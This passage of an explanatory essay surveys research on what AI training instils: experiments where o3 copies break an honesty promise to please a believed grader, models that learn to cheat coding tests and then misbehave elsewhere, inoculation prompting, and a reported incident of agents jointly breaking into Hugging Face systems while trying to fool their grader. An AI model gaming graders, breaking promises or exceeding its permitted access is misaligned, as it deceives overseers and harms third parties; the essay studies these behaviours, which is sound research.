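The kludge is an adaptation-executer. People are a limited precedent for it, because a language model can read about how companies train language models, whereas a squirrel could not find out what selection was favouring.

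In a later post of his own, Mallen says the model leaves out some important causes. A system may reflect on its aims and revise them, and this might matter more than anything else. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from ancestral selection, and something similar could happen among AI systems that remember and communicate with each other after release. The model also ignores the particular ways a motivation first appears. The claim that all three patterns behave alike assumes that training has a single best behaviour and that each pattern has reached it.

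### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these motives by experiment. It used copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at various points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

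The researchers made two versions of each saved copy by training it further on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were the other way round. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
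|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is similar to moving the mouse's cheese, except that the experimenters changed what the model believed about the consequences of its actions. They had to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because, in preliminary trials with only one set of preferences, models inferred that the other authorities probably wanted the same thing.

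Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

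This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on what the grader rewards, which counts against a confident reading of Turner's essay. It doesn't contradict Turner's definition, on which a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, because the model here was finishing a task it thought would score well. It also doesn't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both would try to score well. The invented documents may have had side effects too. Both versions of the earlier copy broke the promise less often than that copy had before reading the documents, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty.

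### A language model's map of a maze

A goal can also come from a user's instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, to move to a goal square in a grid with walls. The model made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, but did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal.

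When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the useless key in place, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, its training explains a habit that interferes with the goal in its instructions.

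The researchers then used a second, small network to reconstruct each grid from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The second network got about 70% of the squares right and generally placed the goal in roughly the right area. The researchers used these reconstructed maps to test whether the model's wrong moves were sensible moves on a wrong map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the route, but the result shows why failure alone is poor evidence that a system lacks a goal.

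However, the model may not use this map. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves by altering the activity, but only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The evidence that a plan drives behaviour is therefore much stronger for the Sokoban network.

### Rewarding the same cheating under different instructions

The model's instructions can also affect what it learns from a reward. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks taken from the company's real training. Models trained to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *Alignment by Socialization*. Anthropic then repeated the training with instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%, according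 to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had studied the same technique in simpler cases. They trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model wrote in English but still in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Gradient descent adjusts the model to reduce a measure of error, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the training text. If the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the error is about 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the error is about 0.05, which leaves little to correct. Wichers,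 Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that instructions work better during training if they strongly draw out the unwanted behaviour before training, which fits this explanation.

The technique has limits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) warns that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated instructions, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. But Anthropic's result still shows that a list of rewarded actions is an incomplete account of a model's training. Two models can cheat in the same way for the same reward and develop different dispositions because they were given different instructions at the time.

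### What a training record can establish

Training leaves far better records than evolution does. Researchers can save a network at every stage and repeat the training with one thing changed, so they can test directly whether a behaviour exists because it was rewarded. Biologists, by contrast, needed thousands of pottery fragments and ancient genomes to investigate the spread of milk digestion.

A record can also rule out some goals. A chatbot's helpfulness may raise its maker's share price, but if its inputs have never carried information about the price, the chatbot can't adjust its behaviour to it, any more than Filan's liver can adjust to his bank balance.

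Inferring a network's training history from its behaviour is riskier. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the grader, but Brennan and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired such behaviour.

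Their model shows how misleading an individual's behaviour can be. Suppose the environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule in the other 20%, and only agents that chose the rewarded action leave copies. An agent that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but if all its copies do the same, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. A line that splits its copies 80 to 20 between the task and the rule grows fastest in the long run, even though each copy succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An observer who watched one copy follow the rule might think it was bad at seeking reward, or that it valued the rule for its own sake, when selection had favoured the mixture.

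When two possible goals always went together in training, researchers have to separate them to find out which one the system learned. A simple change, such as painting a door blue, can be enough. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a level but had learned to run to the right, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Neither fault is visible while the coin stays on the right and the hospitals stay the same.

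Behaviour in new situations is less informative if the system can recognise a test, so evidence from inside the network is needed. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied said they would follow users' preferences because graders would reward that. They report that a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, a later model, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

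Filan's programmer could try the same thing before using his controller. If he finds something inside that looks like an objective, he can alter it and see whether the controller's plans change to match.
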